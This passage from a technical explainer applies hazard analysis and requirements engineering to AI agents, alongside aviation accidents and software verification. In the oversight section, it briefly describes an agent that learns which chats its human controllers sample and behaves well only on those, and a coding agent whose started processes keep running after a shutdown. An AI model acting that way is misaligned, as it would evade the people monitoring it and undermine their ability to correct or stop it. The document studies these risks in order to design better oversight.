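| Managers | How long to keep records, and how many requests each approver handles | Number of requests cleared |
| Legal staff | Which records to hold | Notices of lawsuits |
| Approver | Whether to approve each deletion | The approval screen |
| Agent | Which records to delete | Flags and approvals |
| Backup program | When to discard old copies | Age of each copy |

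Even this rough version shows that none of the five finds out if a deletion was wrong. Managers, for instance, can see how fast approvers work but not how many mistakes they make.

The third step takes each instruction in turn and asks how it could create a hazard. There are four ways: a controller can withhold it, give it, mistime it, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. For the approver's instruction to delete a record, the search might produce these unsafe control actions:

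| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The approver does not approve deletion of a record that the company must erase | H2 |
| Given | The approver approves deletion of a record that the company still needs | H1 |
| Mistimed | The approver approves a deletion before legal staff have entered a hold that has already reached them | H1 |
| Kept up too long | An approval stays valid after the agent has acted on it, and a repeated message deletes the restored record | H1 |

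Inverting the last entry gives the clause missing from S, which is that each approval permits only one deletion. An analyst could have found the gap this way without knowing about the similar one in IronFleet, though it is easier to find a gap one already knows about. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, but that applies only to the headings. The analyst still has to think of the circumstances under each.

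In the last step, the analyst asks how each unsafe control action could happen. An aircraft's automatic brakes may fail to engage on landing because their controller has not detected the touchdown. The analyst must then look for the cause, such as a wet runway where the wheels skim over the water and turn too slowly for the sensors. A correct instruction can also fail to take effect, as when the brakes engage but the aircraft keeps sliding. In the deletion example, the approver might approve deleting a needed record because the screen omits a hold, or because the managers' target allows ten seconds for each request. Legal staff might enter a hold on time, but in a system that updates the database only overnight.

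All this takes judgement. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI company's coding agent, and they accept that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards in the same material. If an analyst draws an instruction as feedback, STPA's last step will usually reveal the same problems, because it also examines missing and delayed feedback. Omitting a loss is more serious, because the analyst traces every later result back to a listed loss and may have no reason to look for the causes of a missing one. The list of losses is therefore the part most worth having a second person write independently.

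STPA is also laborious. Carlucci and colleagues analysed only three controllers and seven kinds of instruction, but identified 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 scenarios. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) call the method "systematic, exhaustive, and tedious" in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. Leveson and Thomas maintain that it costs much less than older methods, but they are its advocates and give no figures. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends that AI companies try it on a narrow problem first to learn its costs and benefits, and estimates that somebody who already works in system safety can learn it within a few weeks. An agent with a handful of tools would suit such a trial.

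### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use an adapted form of STPA to produce a formal specification. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, with tools to list events, update an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as an existing work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

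The analysis starts with the people who have a stake in the agent. The user is a direct stakeholder and the others invited to an event are indirect ones. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues then look for behaviour that could lead to each loss, and arrive at two requirements. In short:

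- **REQ1:** notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
- **REQ2:** whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

Software cannot enforce words like "essential" and "promptly", so each requirement needs a specification in terms of data and tool calls:

- **SPEC1:** the details of an event are private to the people attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Users may confirm these privacy labels. Every email must exclude data that is private from its recipient.
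- **SPEC2:** every update to an event is directly followed by one email to each person attending.

SPEC1 restricts where information can flow, while SPEC2 restricts the order of events. SPEC1 would have prevented the leak even if nobody recognised that the appointment was sensitive, because the colleagues were not attending it and so could not be emailed its details. A language model screening outgoing emails would have had to infer the sensitivity from the appointment's title, and could have failed.

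A program outside the agent would check each tool call before it took effect and apply one of four levels of enforcement:

| Level | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids an action | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | The agent must email each person attending after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | The first such email to each person needs no confirmation |
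| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Privacy and prompt notice can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never send the notices that SPEC2 requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent while it writes the email, which avoids this problem. If their analysis had included only losses to the user, an agent that emailed nobody would have looked perfectly safe.

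They tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every execution of a model up to a chosen size. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found executions in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found no such executions, but it still found useful ones, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without leaking private data. This shows that the rules did not prevent leaks simply by stopping the agent from doing anything.

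This work demonstrates feasibility. The search covered only executions up to a limited length, so it could not rule out leaks in longer ones, and it examined a model rather than a working agent. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls or measured how often it would interrupt users. The rules also depend on labels that mark which data is private. The researchers propose that every tool supply these labels through an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If a tool wrongly labels a medical appointment as public, a rule that relies on the label will let the appointment's details through.

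The adapted method also has no control structure, so the analysis does not show who maintains the labels or who would find out if one were wrong.

### People who oversee AI systems

Two other studies include human overseers in the control structure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, imagine an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any plan for a bombing. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified. Human controllers read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with threats they learn of from other sources. If the agent performs badly, they can adjust or withdraw it.

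One unsafe control action is that the controllers withdraw or modify an inadequate agent too late. Inverting it gives the constraint that the controllers must withdraw or correct an inadequate agent before it misses a threat. To do this, they need feedback that reveals the inadequacy in time, and sampling may not provide it. If one unflagged chat in 10,000 contains a missed plot, a random sample of 100 unflagged chats has only about a 1 percent chance of including one. Barrett and colleagues add that the agent might learn to predict which chats the controllers will sample and behave well only on those.

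Their list also includes a controller who "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into service. This entry breaks Leveson and Thomas's rules, which say that an unsafe control action should state the actual condition, here that the agent is still inadequate. The controller's mistaken belief is only one possible explanation, and writing it into the action makes it easy to overlook others, such as pressure from a superior who wants the agent running again.

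Carlucci and colleagues examine an AI company that uses its own coding agent internally. The controllers are a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which writes code and runs commands on the company's systems. They list six losses, including loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The corresponding constraint requires the time needed for detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, and nobody could test it. A testable version would require that the overseers can detect and stop any action that affects safety before it does irreversible harm.

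The description of the company comes from public documents, so it shows what such an analysis can find but is not evidence about any one developer. Where those documents give a figure, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. If a company relied on this review alone, the constraint would fail for any irreversible harm the agent could do during the session. The oversight team might also fail despite ordering a shutdown promptly, because processes the agent had started could keep running after the agent stopped.

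### Help from language models

Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to draft their roughly 250 scenarios and another to group them into about 30 types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

In an early study, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of emergency braking in cars and electricity demand management with experts' published analyses. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work without human intervention, but experts who worked with it through repeated exchanges could outperform experts alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA produced more relevant results, although ChatGPT's results tended to be less comprehensive.

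Models have improved greatly since then, and ordinary software can partly fix patchy coverage. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, instruction and kind of unsafe control action. To prevent omissions, the language model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It also checks for common language model errors, such as citing a nonexistent safety standard or writing a constraint too vague to test.

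They then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 known principles for such tools it recovered. Twenty-one of the principles concern the analysis that the tool writes, and eight concern the machinery around it, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. The choice of model mattered: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 and all eight, while a weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. However, a program did the counting by searching for particular wording, so the count shows that a topic came up, not that the analysis of it was right. When a language model judged the same material, its agreement with the program was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

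Two analyses can be hard to compare when they use different names for the same controllers. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models for this reason. Matching names by shared words helped, but still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than comparing meanings. Two people who want to compare their analyses should therefore agree on names first.

This evidence supports using a model for the tedious work of filling in the grid and suggesting scenarios. It gives much less support for letting a model choose the losses or draw the boundary, because a slot-filling tool only creates slots for controllers already in the control structure.

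### Where to stop

Tracing the causes of a loss backwards has no natural end. The approver's mistakes depend on the managers' targets, which depend on the company's finances, which depend on interest rates. A rule that includes whatever can cause or prevent a listed loss is simple but too broad, as the Tempe crash shows. It correctly includes Uber's software, its operator and managers, and Volvo's emergency braking, but it also includes the company that streamed the television show and whoever laid out the road.

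Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around the parts over which the system's designers have some control. Combining the two ideas gives a rule with two questions:

1. Could this person, machine or organisation cause or prevent a listed loss? If not, leave it out.
2. Can the organisation that runs the agent change how it behaves? If so, put it inside the boundary and give it a constraint. If not, leave it outside, write down what the analysis assumes about it, and do not trace its causes any further.

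In Tempe, this puts Volvo's emergency braking inside the boundary, because Uber had arranged for it to switch off and could have kept it on. Pedestrians fall outside, so the analysis needs an assumption about where they cross. Uber already knew enough to reject the assumption that they cross only at crosswalks. The streaming company and the road's designers also fall outside, and the analysis can cover both by assuming that operators have distractions within reach and that road design encourages people to cross.

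The rule also changes the deletion example:

| Candidate | Could it cause or prevent a loss? | Can the company change its behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who set approvers' targets | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Sales staff who use the records | Yes, by noticing that one is missing | Yes | Inside |
| Supplier of the language model | Yes, if a new version selects different records | Partly, by contract and choice of version | Inside as far as the company's choices go, outside beyond that |
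| Court that asks for records | Yes | No | Outside, with an assumption about how much notice it gives |
| Payroll program | No, provided it cannot reach the database | Not needed | Left out |

The managers, the sales staff and the supplier were missing from E1 to E4. The sales staff are easy to overlook because they have no part in deletion, but they may be the only people who would notice a wrong deletion while a backup still exists. Even the decision to leave out the payroll program depends on its access, which somebody has to check.

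Different organisations will answer the second question differently. Carlucci and colleagues draw their boundary around the AI company and list the losses that matter to it, so they count harm to the public mainly as a liability for the company. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. A government that asked the same two questions would put the company inside the boundary, because it can change how companies behave. Barrett and colleagues leave higher management and regulators out of their study to keep it manageable, but an intelligence agency that applied the rule to its own agent would have to include its managers.

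An organisation might also claim to have no control over something awkward, such as tired approvers. The rule limits this by requiring a written assumption, which others can challenge, about anything left outside the system. A company that treats fatigue as beyond its control has to state whether approvers stay alert all day. If it states that they do not, it cannot rely on them to catch wrong deletions.

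The two questions limit how far outwards the analysis goes, but not how much detail it contains. Leveson and Thomas start with broad groups, treating two or three pilots as one flight crew, and add detail later. Approvers can likewise remain a single entry until some of them need a different constraint, for example because only senior approvers may release records that have been under a legal hold.

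## Writing requirements about the world and assumptions about the surroundings

A specification has to state what the analysis assumes about things outside the system boundary. Vague assumptions are hard to test. For example, E1 is the assumption that the "expired" flag is right, but it does not specify what the flag must be right about, or at what moment.

It helps to write the requirement first, without mentioning the agent. In the lecture slides *Requirements and Risks*, Kang starts by listing the things in the environment and the parts of the machine, then states the requirement in terms of the environment, identifies what the environment and the machine share, writes the assumptions, writes the specification, and checks that the requirement follows from them. If it doesn't, the process starts again. For a lane-keeping system, the requirement is that the car does not veer out of its lane.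 A passenger could check that without knowing that the car contains a computer. The passenger could not check "The software recognises the lane markings" in the same way, and that statement could be true even while the car is drifting onto the verge.

The assumptions then have to connect the requirement to what the agent senses and does. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, uses the example of a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver sets off:

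- **Requirement:** MotorRaising → HandbrakeReleased
- **Specification:** motor.Regime = 'up' → handBrakeCtrl = 'off'
- **Sensing assumption:** motor.Regime = 'up' ↔ MotorRaising
- **Acting assumption:** handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ↔ HandbrakeReleased

The requirement and the specification look almost identical, but the requirement is about an engine and a brake, while the specification is about two variables in a computer. We can derive the requirement by replacing each variable in the specification with the physical fact that an assumption ties to it. If the engine-speed sensor sticks or the brake cable snaps, one of the replacements is no longer valid.

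Digital surroundings need the same assumptions, because a database field is a kind of sensor and a command to a tool is a kind of actuator.

| Assumption about | Car | Deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The engine-speed reading matches the engine | The flag matches the company's need for the record |
| Acting | The brake releases on command | The record disappears from every copy on command |
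| Other influences | Nothing except the accelerator speeds up the engine | No other program sets flags |

Van Lamsweerde also separates assumptions by what makes them true. Some rest on physical laws. Some are hypotheses that usually hold, for example that nobody uses the handbrake below −50°. Others are expectations about people, for example that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. Software cannot enforce these expectations, so they may need support from training or written procedures.

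### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing a pilot and a passenger. Software engineers have since taught the accident as an example of a false assumption. In Kang's version, the requirement was that reverse thrust, which directs engine exhaust forwards to slow the aircraft, should be available if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. The software made it available if and only if the wheels were turning, on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. On the wet runway the tyres aquaplaned, skimming over the water without turning, so the software kept reverse thrust unavailable.

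The accident was more complicated than that. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives a separate condition for each of the three braking devices:

| Device | Condition for working |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
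| Reverse thrust | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs turning at over 80 percent of a computed reference speed |

Reverse thrust therefore did not depend on the wheels turning. This matches the crew manual, which requires a signal that the main landing gear is compressed. Ladkin (1995) reproduces the manual's text in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*.

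The shock absorbers did not compress because they carried too little weight. Air traffic control had warned the pilots of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached fast, and they touched down leaning to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels met the runway 770 metres from its start. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at this speed the wings still carried 51.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. Compressing one shock absorber took 6.3 tonnes. The left one registered nine seconds after the right, by which time the aircraft had covered another 755 metres of the 2,800-metre runway.

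Turning wheels could also have released the spoilers without the shock absorbers, but Leyman concludes that aquaplaning kept the wheels from turning fast enough. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left shock absorber compressed, and they worked poorly. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h).

For the spoilers, a corrected version of the assumption is that the aircraft is on the ground if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels are turning fast enough. Any "if and only if" is worth writing as two assumptions, because the two halves fail in different ways. The first assumption here is that the aircraft is on the ground whenever the sensors indicate it. This protects against spoilers opening in flight, and it held. The second is that the sensors indicate the ground whenever the aircraft is on it, which was false for nine seconds.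 With the Mars Polar Lander, the first half failed when sensors indicated a landing 40 metres up.

Even the corrected version leaves open what the requirement means by "on the ground". For nine seconds the aircraft had wheels on the runway on one side only, and whether the assumption held during that time depends on the definition. Van Lamsweerde credits Michael Jackson with insisting on such definitions. Airbus chose differently for its A330 and A340, where, according to Leyman, one main leg and the nose wheel are enough.

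The crew manual made this harder to notice. Its condition for the spoilers was "At MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear), which describes an event in the world, but the software was responding to a sensor. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin lists 30 variables in the manual's account of the brakes and identifies eight as internal representations of conditions outside the computer. He proposes giving each of these eight a second variable, with the same name prefixed by "sensed-". A reader who sees both "touchdown" and "sensed-touchdown" is more likely to ask when they could differ.

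A second assumption about data failed. The control tower told the pilots the wind was from ahead and to the right, but its weather data arrived late, and by touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilots had a more current reading on their own display but did not act on it.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and found that the braking logic and gaps in the manual had also affected what the crew did. Leyman calculated that the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,745 metres without the delay in braking, after 2,350 without aquaplaning, and after 2,225 at the manual's limits for speed and tailwind. Any one of these changes would have kept it on the runway, so Leyman sees no point in singling out one cause. A specification needs to include every assumption that would have made a difference, regardless of which one an investigator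 later blames.

### Looking for obstacles

Van Lamsweerde's method is for finding false assumptions before an accident, when they are harder to see than afterwards. The analyst supposes that each assumption is false and asks how that could happen. Each answer is an obstacle, a condition that can prevent a requirement from being met. The analyst then breaks each obstacle down into its causes until experts can judge how likely and how serious the causes are.

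For example, the designers of the handbrake want it to release when the driver wants to set off. They assume that a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator, and that the engine speeds up if and only if somebody presses it. The negation of the second assumption includes the case where the engine speeds up without anybody pressing the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so a parked car could release its own handbrake on a hot day.

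Van Lamsweerde suggests releasing the handbrake only if the engine speeds up and the air conditioning is not responsible, or giving the driver a button. The first repair needs further analysis, because software that only checks whether the air conditioning is on will not release the brake for a driver who sets off with it running. The example also shows the risk of drawing the boundary of an analysis too narrowly, since few people would think to include air conditioning when analysing handbrakes.

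Van Lamsweerde and Letier argue in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) that first drafts of requirements and assumptions are usually too ideal. For instance, a journal's software may assume that reviewers return their reviews within four weeks, but a reviewer may have the wrong deadline, the request may get lost, or the author's file may not open. They want engineers to look for such obstacles before designing the software, when they can still change who does what. A programmer who meets the same problem later can usually only add an error message.

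Their remedies amount to avoiding an obstacle, detecting it in time to act, or tolerating it. All three came up after the Warsaw accident. Leyman understood that Airbus had added logic to partly reduce lift as soon as the aircraft touches down, which helps to avoid the obstacle by putting weight on the wheels sooner. The pilots did detect the obstacle when the one flying tried the wheel brakes, found that they did not work and asked the other for help. But detecting it did little good because the crew could not override the logic, and the commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. Tolerating the obstacle means allowing for a longer landing, and the commission wanted the manual to give corrected distances for fast approaches.

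The method finds only obstacles that follow from facts somebody knows. For example, an analyst who does not know that air conditioning speeds up an engine will not derive this fact by logic.

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) points out that the older methods assume an engineer has written the agent's reasoning by hand. The behaviour of an agent built on a language model, however, depends on prompts and tool descriptions, and the agent chooses its tools while running. The requirement is unaffected because it does not mention the agent, and S still applies to the code that checks the agent's commands. But the assumptions about tools must now hold for any order in which the agent might call them.

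### Three ways to model the surroundings

To check a specification against its surroundings, an engineer needs a model of them. The simplest model is a single fixed scenario, such as one landing, one customer record or one sequence of calls. A more demanding model allows every behaviour that a set of rules permits, regardless of how likely it is. A third attaches probabilities to the behaviours.

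Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022), take the second approach for agent programs that keep explicit beliefs and plans. They describe the environment as an automaton, a set of states with rules that give the possible next states for each one. A state lists what is true at that moment, such as "the weather is harsh", and any new tasks for the agent. The model checker tries every possible next state.

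In each cycle, the environment moves to one of its possible next states, the agent updates its beliefs to match, and then the agent takes one step in its plans. The agent's actions change the environment but not its beliefs. It learns whether an action worked only by sensing the result in the next cycle, because something else may have undone it in the meantime.

Their example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. The rules allow the weather to change, or an object to appear, at almost any moment. The researchers checked whether the drone could ever return to base in harsh weather and found two ways it could. If an object appeared while the drone was still parking, the program counted the search as finished, dropped the parking plan and flew the drone back to base. The weather could also turn harsh just after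 a detection, which the plan for returning did not allow for. The corrected program finishes the search only when the weather is fine, and it also pauses the return in harsh weather. This raised the number of states from 167 to 282, which the tools still handled in about two minutes.

Neither version is certain to finish its mission, because the weather may turn bad every time the drone is about to take off. Proving that either version finishes would require a stronger assumption about the weather.

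Archibald and colleagues' method covers only the environments that their rules allow, though they describe it as covering "all possible environments". In the drone's world, harsh weather clears only after the drone has waited, and then it always clears. Objects never leave. The agent also perceives its surroundings completely and correctly, so an error like the one at Warsaw cannot occur in the model. One could add such errors by giving the automaton Ladkin's two variables, the weather and the sensed weather, with a rule for when they may differ.

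The researchers left probabilities to future work. Van Lamsweerde notes that deriving a specification becomes much harder when a requirement has to hold in only, say, 99 percent of cases. Using probabilities also requires a source for the numbers. But probabilities can distinguish a storm that comes once a week from one that comes once a century, while the automaton treats both the same way.

### A proof about one read

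The difference between a fixed scenario and a set of rules now matters a great deal for ordinary software. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published OSS-Verify, in which an AI agent proves that open-source libraries do not crash. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and what it leaves out.

A library's environment consists of its clients, the programs that call it. OSS-Verify represents them by a fuzz harness, a small test driver that already exists for many libraries. The harness takes a string of random bytes and passes it to the library, usually through one fixed sequence of calls. OSS-Verify compiles the library and the harness into a single program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes, and combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux. The agent then writes a proof, typically about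 600,000 lines long, that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. A separate program checks the proof. If the agent finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the same property of the repaired version.

OSS-Verify covered 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. Some of these appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, and random testing would probably miss them. Each harness served as a specification, so nobody had to write one.

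Lim and colleagues show the problems this causes with a small library for reading a stream of data. A client opens the stream, reads from it any number of times, and closes it. The library stores the stream's length, cap, and the current position, pos. A client may request more bytes than remain, so the library should limit each request to cap − pos bytes, but it mistakenly limits it to cap bytes.

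The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read pos is 0, so cap and cap − pos are equal and the mistake has no effect. The proof that this harness never crashes is correct for every input. Suppose a client opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice. After the first read, pos is 40 and only 24 bytes remain. The second request is smaller than 64, so the library does not reduce it and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream.

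The harness has to allow every legal sequence of calls to the library and no others. Lim and colleagues call this a verification harness. Calling the functions in random order would not work, because some orders are illegal. For example, a client that reads before opening anything may crash, but that is the client's fault and not evidence of a bug in the library.

They build one from two kinds of rule. The first kind concerns the order of calls: a client may read or close only an open stream, and may have only one open at a time. In temporal logic, the rule about reading is

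¬read W open ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

W means "unless and until", G means "always" and X means "from the next call on". So nobody may read before the first open, and after any close nobody may read until the next open. The second kind of rule concerns data, such as the rule that a client must not ask for more bytes than its buffer can hold.

The harness then treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects a call and its argument, and the harness skips any call that would break a rule. Some inputs now produce two reads in a row. The attempted proof fails on these inputs, which exposes the bug. The contents of the stream remain unrestricted because the library must handle malformed data.

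AI agents wrote such harnesses for 29 of the libraries in OSS-Verify, working from the code and documentation, and the researchers reviewed them. On average, the old harnesses called 22.1 percent of a library's functions and the new ones called 89.3 percent. For cJSON, the figure rose from 6.5 to 100 percent. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size. These percentages don't measure call sequences, so a fuzz harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

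Lim and colleagues have not proved the new harnesses and have released them as a challenge to others. Proving them requires finding a fact that stays true after any number of legal calls, such as that pos never exceeds cap, and showing that every function preserves it, because a proof can no longer follow one path from start to finish. Testing with the harnesses has already found new bugs.

### Assuming too much and too little

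An environment model that assumes too much leaves out things that really happen, so a proof can succeed even though the system fails. The fuzz harness has this problem because it leaves out second reads. If a model assumes too little, it includes things that never happen or that are somebody else's fault, and the proof fails even though the system is correct. An example is a harness that reads before opening.

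Assuming too much is more dangerous, because a successful proof gives nobody a reason to look further. It is also easy to do. In the *Pre-QED* example, the verification harness that should represent every well-behaved client has a 64-byte buffer but draws read lengths only from 0 to 63, so it omits 64, the length the fuzz harness uses. It also allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues say elsewhere that clients may have several. Neither omission hides the bug in the example, but a library with a fault that appears only with two open streams would pass.

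Assuming too little about the surroundings causes visible trouble, which engineers may be tempted to remove by adding assumptions. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, describe a disciplined way to decide when an assumption is justified. They tested a simulated car that brakes when a trained model detects a pedestrian, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right and in some bad weather. For each failure, they ask whether the car is meant to handle that scenario. If it is, as with a child crossing the road, the failure is valid and somebody has to change the system or the requirement. If it isn't, as may be the case with extreme fog, the failure is spurious and the engineers should write down the limit they had assumed.

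Adding "no extreme fog" to the assumptions removes the failure from the analysis, but the car can still drive into fog. Somebody has to make such an assumption true, for instance by preventing the car from driving itself when visibility is poor. In the extreme case, as Kang notes, the assumptions contradict the specification. Any requirement then follows from the two together, so the proof is worthless.

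It is safer to begin with weak assumptions and strengthen one only when a proof fails without the stronger version and evidence supports it.

### A flag that is out of date

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use the term "accuracy goal" for the aim of keeping software's record of the world consistent with the world. E1 is an accuracy goal with two parts. The first is that the company does not need any flagged record, and only this part protects against losing a needed one. The second is that every record the company no longer needs is flagged, which matters for erasing personal data on time.

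Suppose that a program runs every night and flags the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years. One night it flags a record. At nine the next morning the customer places an order, and at noon the agent reads the flag and deletes the record. The flag was correct when the program set it but no longer correct by the time the agent read it, like the tower's wind report at Warsaw. In Ladkin's terms, the database contains only "sensed-expired" data.

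Negating the first half of E1 gives the case to explain: a record has the flag and the company needs it.

| Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer has returned since the last nightly run | Avoid: look for new activity at the moment of deletion |
| Somebody restored the record from a backup with its old flag | Avoid: clear the flag whenever a record is restored |
| The record came from another system with the wrong date | Detect: compare a sample of flagged records with invoices |
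| The need appears only in somebody's email | Tolerate: keep deleted records recoverable for 30 days |

The last response conflicts with the duty to erase old data, unless the company starts the 30-day period early enough for it to end before the deadline.

A modeller can test the first response with an automaton. To isolate E1, the modeller assumes that the approver approves everything. Each state shows whether the company needs the record and whether the record has a flag. The company may start to need a record at any moment, and the nightly program flags only records that nobody needs when it runs. A search of this model quickly finds the sequence above of flag, order and deletion. The search would have found nothing wrong if the modeller had assumed that the company can never again need an expired record. Without any assumption about the nightly program, any record might have a flag at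 any time, and only an agent that never deleted anything would pass.

Probabilities show how much the problem matters. If the agent deletes 10,000 records a day and one flagged record in 50,000 is needed again before it is deleted, the company loses a needed record about once every five days. That average would not hold during a product recall, when many old customers might return on the same morning.

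The repair changes both S and E1. S now also requires the code that enforces it to check that the record has no order, claim or legal hold newer than its flag. The check and the deletion must form a single database transaction, a group of steps that the database carries out as one, so that no order can be added between them. E1 becomes the assumption that the company does not need a record when the nightly program flags it, and that any later need is entered in the database before the agent deletes the record. This assumption can still be false if, for example, a clerk takes a warranty claim by telephone in the morning and enters it after lunch, and the agent deletes the record in between.

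## Describing the interface and what the operator believes

E2 is the assumption that the approval screen shows what the agent will delete. To test it, an engineer has to describe the agent, the screen and what the operator believes.

Much of the work on this problem comes from aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Its autopilot could descend at a set rate or at a set angle, and according to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the pilots probably confused the two. They intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, which meant about 1,000 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. This is an example of mode confusion, in which a machine is in a different state from the one its operator believes it is in.

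### Three state machines

An engineer can look for mode confusion with three descriptions, each in the form of states and rules for moving between them:

- **The machine:** its modes, and how each event changes them.
- **The display:** what the operator sees in each state of the machine.
- **The mental model:** what the operator believes, and how actions and the display change that belief.

A model checker runs the three together and searches for a moment when the operator's next action will have an effect the operator does not expect.

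A simplified autopilot has a rate mode, an angle mode, a button that switches between them and a display that shows only the number 3.3. The autopilot starts in rate mode. One pilot presses the button to select an angle. The other pilot doesn't notice and presses it too, which puts the autopilot back in rate mode. Both pilots believe that they have selected an angle, and they can't tell from the display that they are wrong. If the display also showed the name of the mode, either pilot could discover the mistake.

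A display does not need to distinguish every state of the machine. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure for generating an interface and its user manual, focusing on what information the interface carries. In their procedure, two states can look the same if no later event will make the difference matter to the user. For example, drivers of automatic cars can usually ignore which gear the car is in, but may need to know before a steep descent.

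Bredereke and Lankenau also compare a machine with the user's model of it, searching for three kinds of mismatch. In an "error" state, the machine and the user's model disagree about the current mode. In a "blocking" state, the machine can change in a way that the user's model leaves out. In an "augmenting" state, the user expects a change that the machine will not make.

### The climb past 5,000 feet

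*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should level the aircraft off at the chosen height. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of that mode. Because the capture was disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

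Rushby models the autopilot with only two variables, its mode and whether the capture is armed. A third variable records whether the pilot believes the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture switches between armed and disarmed | Switches too |
| Pilot selects a climb mode or altitude hold | Enters that mode | No change |
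| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If the capture is armed, starts levelling off and disarms it | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If levelling off or armed, holds the altitude and disarms the capture | Capture has finished |

The pilot should believe that the aircraft will stop at the altitude whenever the capture is armed or the autopilot is levelling off, and at no other time. A program tried the possible events in every order and, in about a quarter of a second, found a sequence of three that breaks this rule: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb mode.

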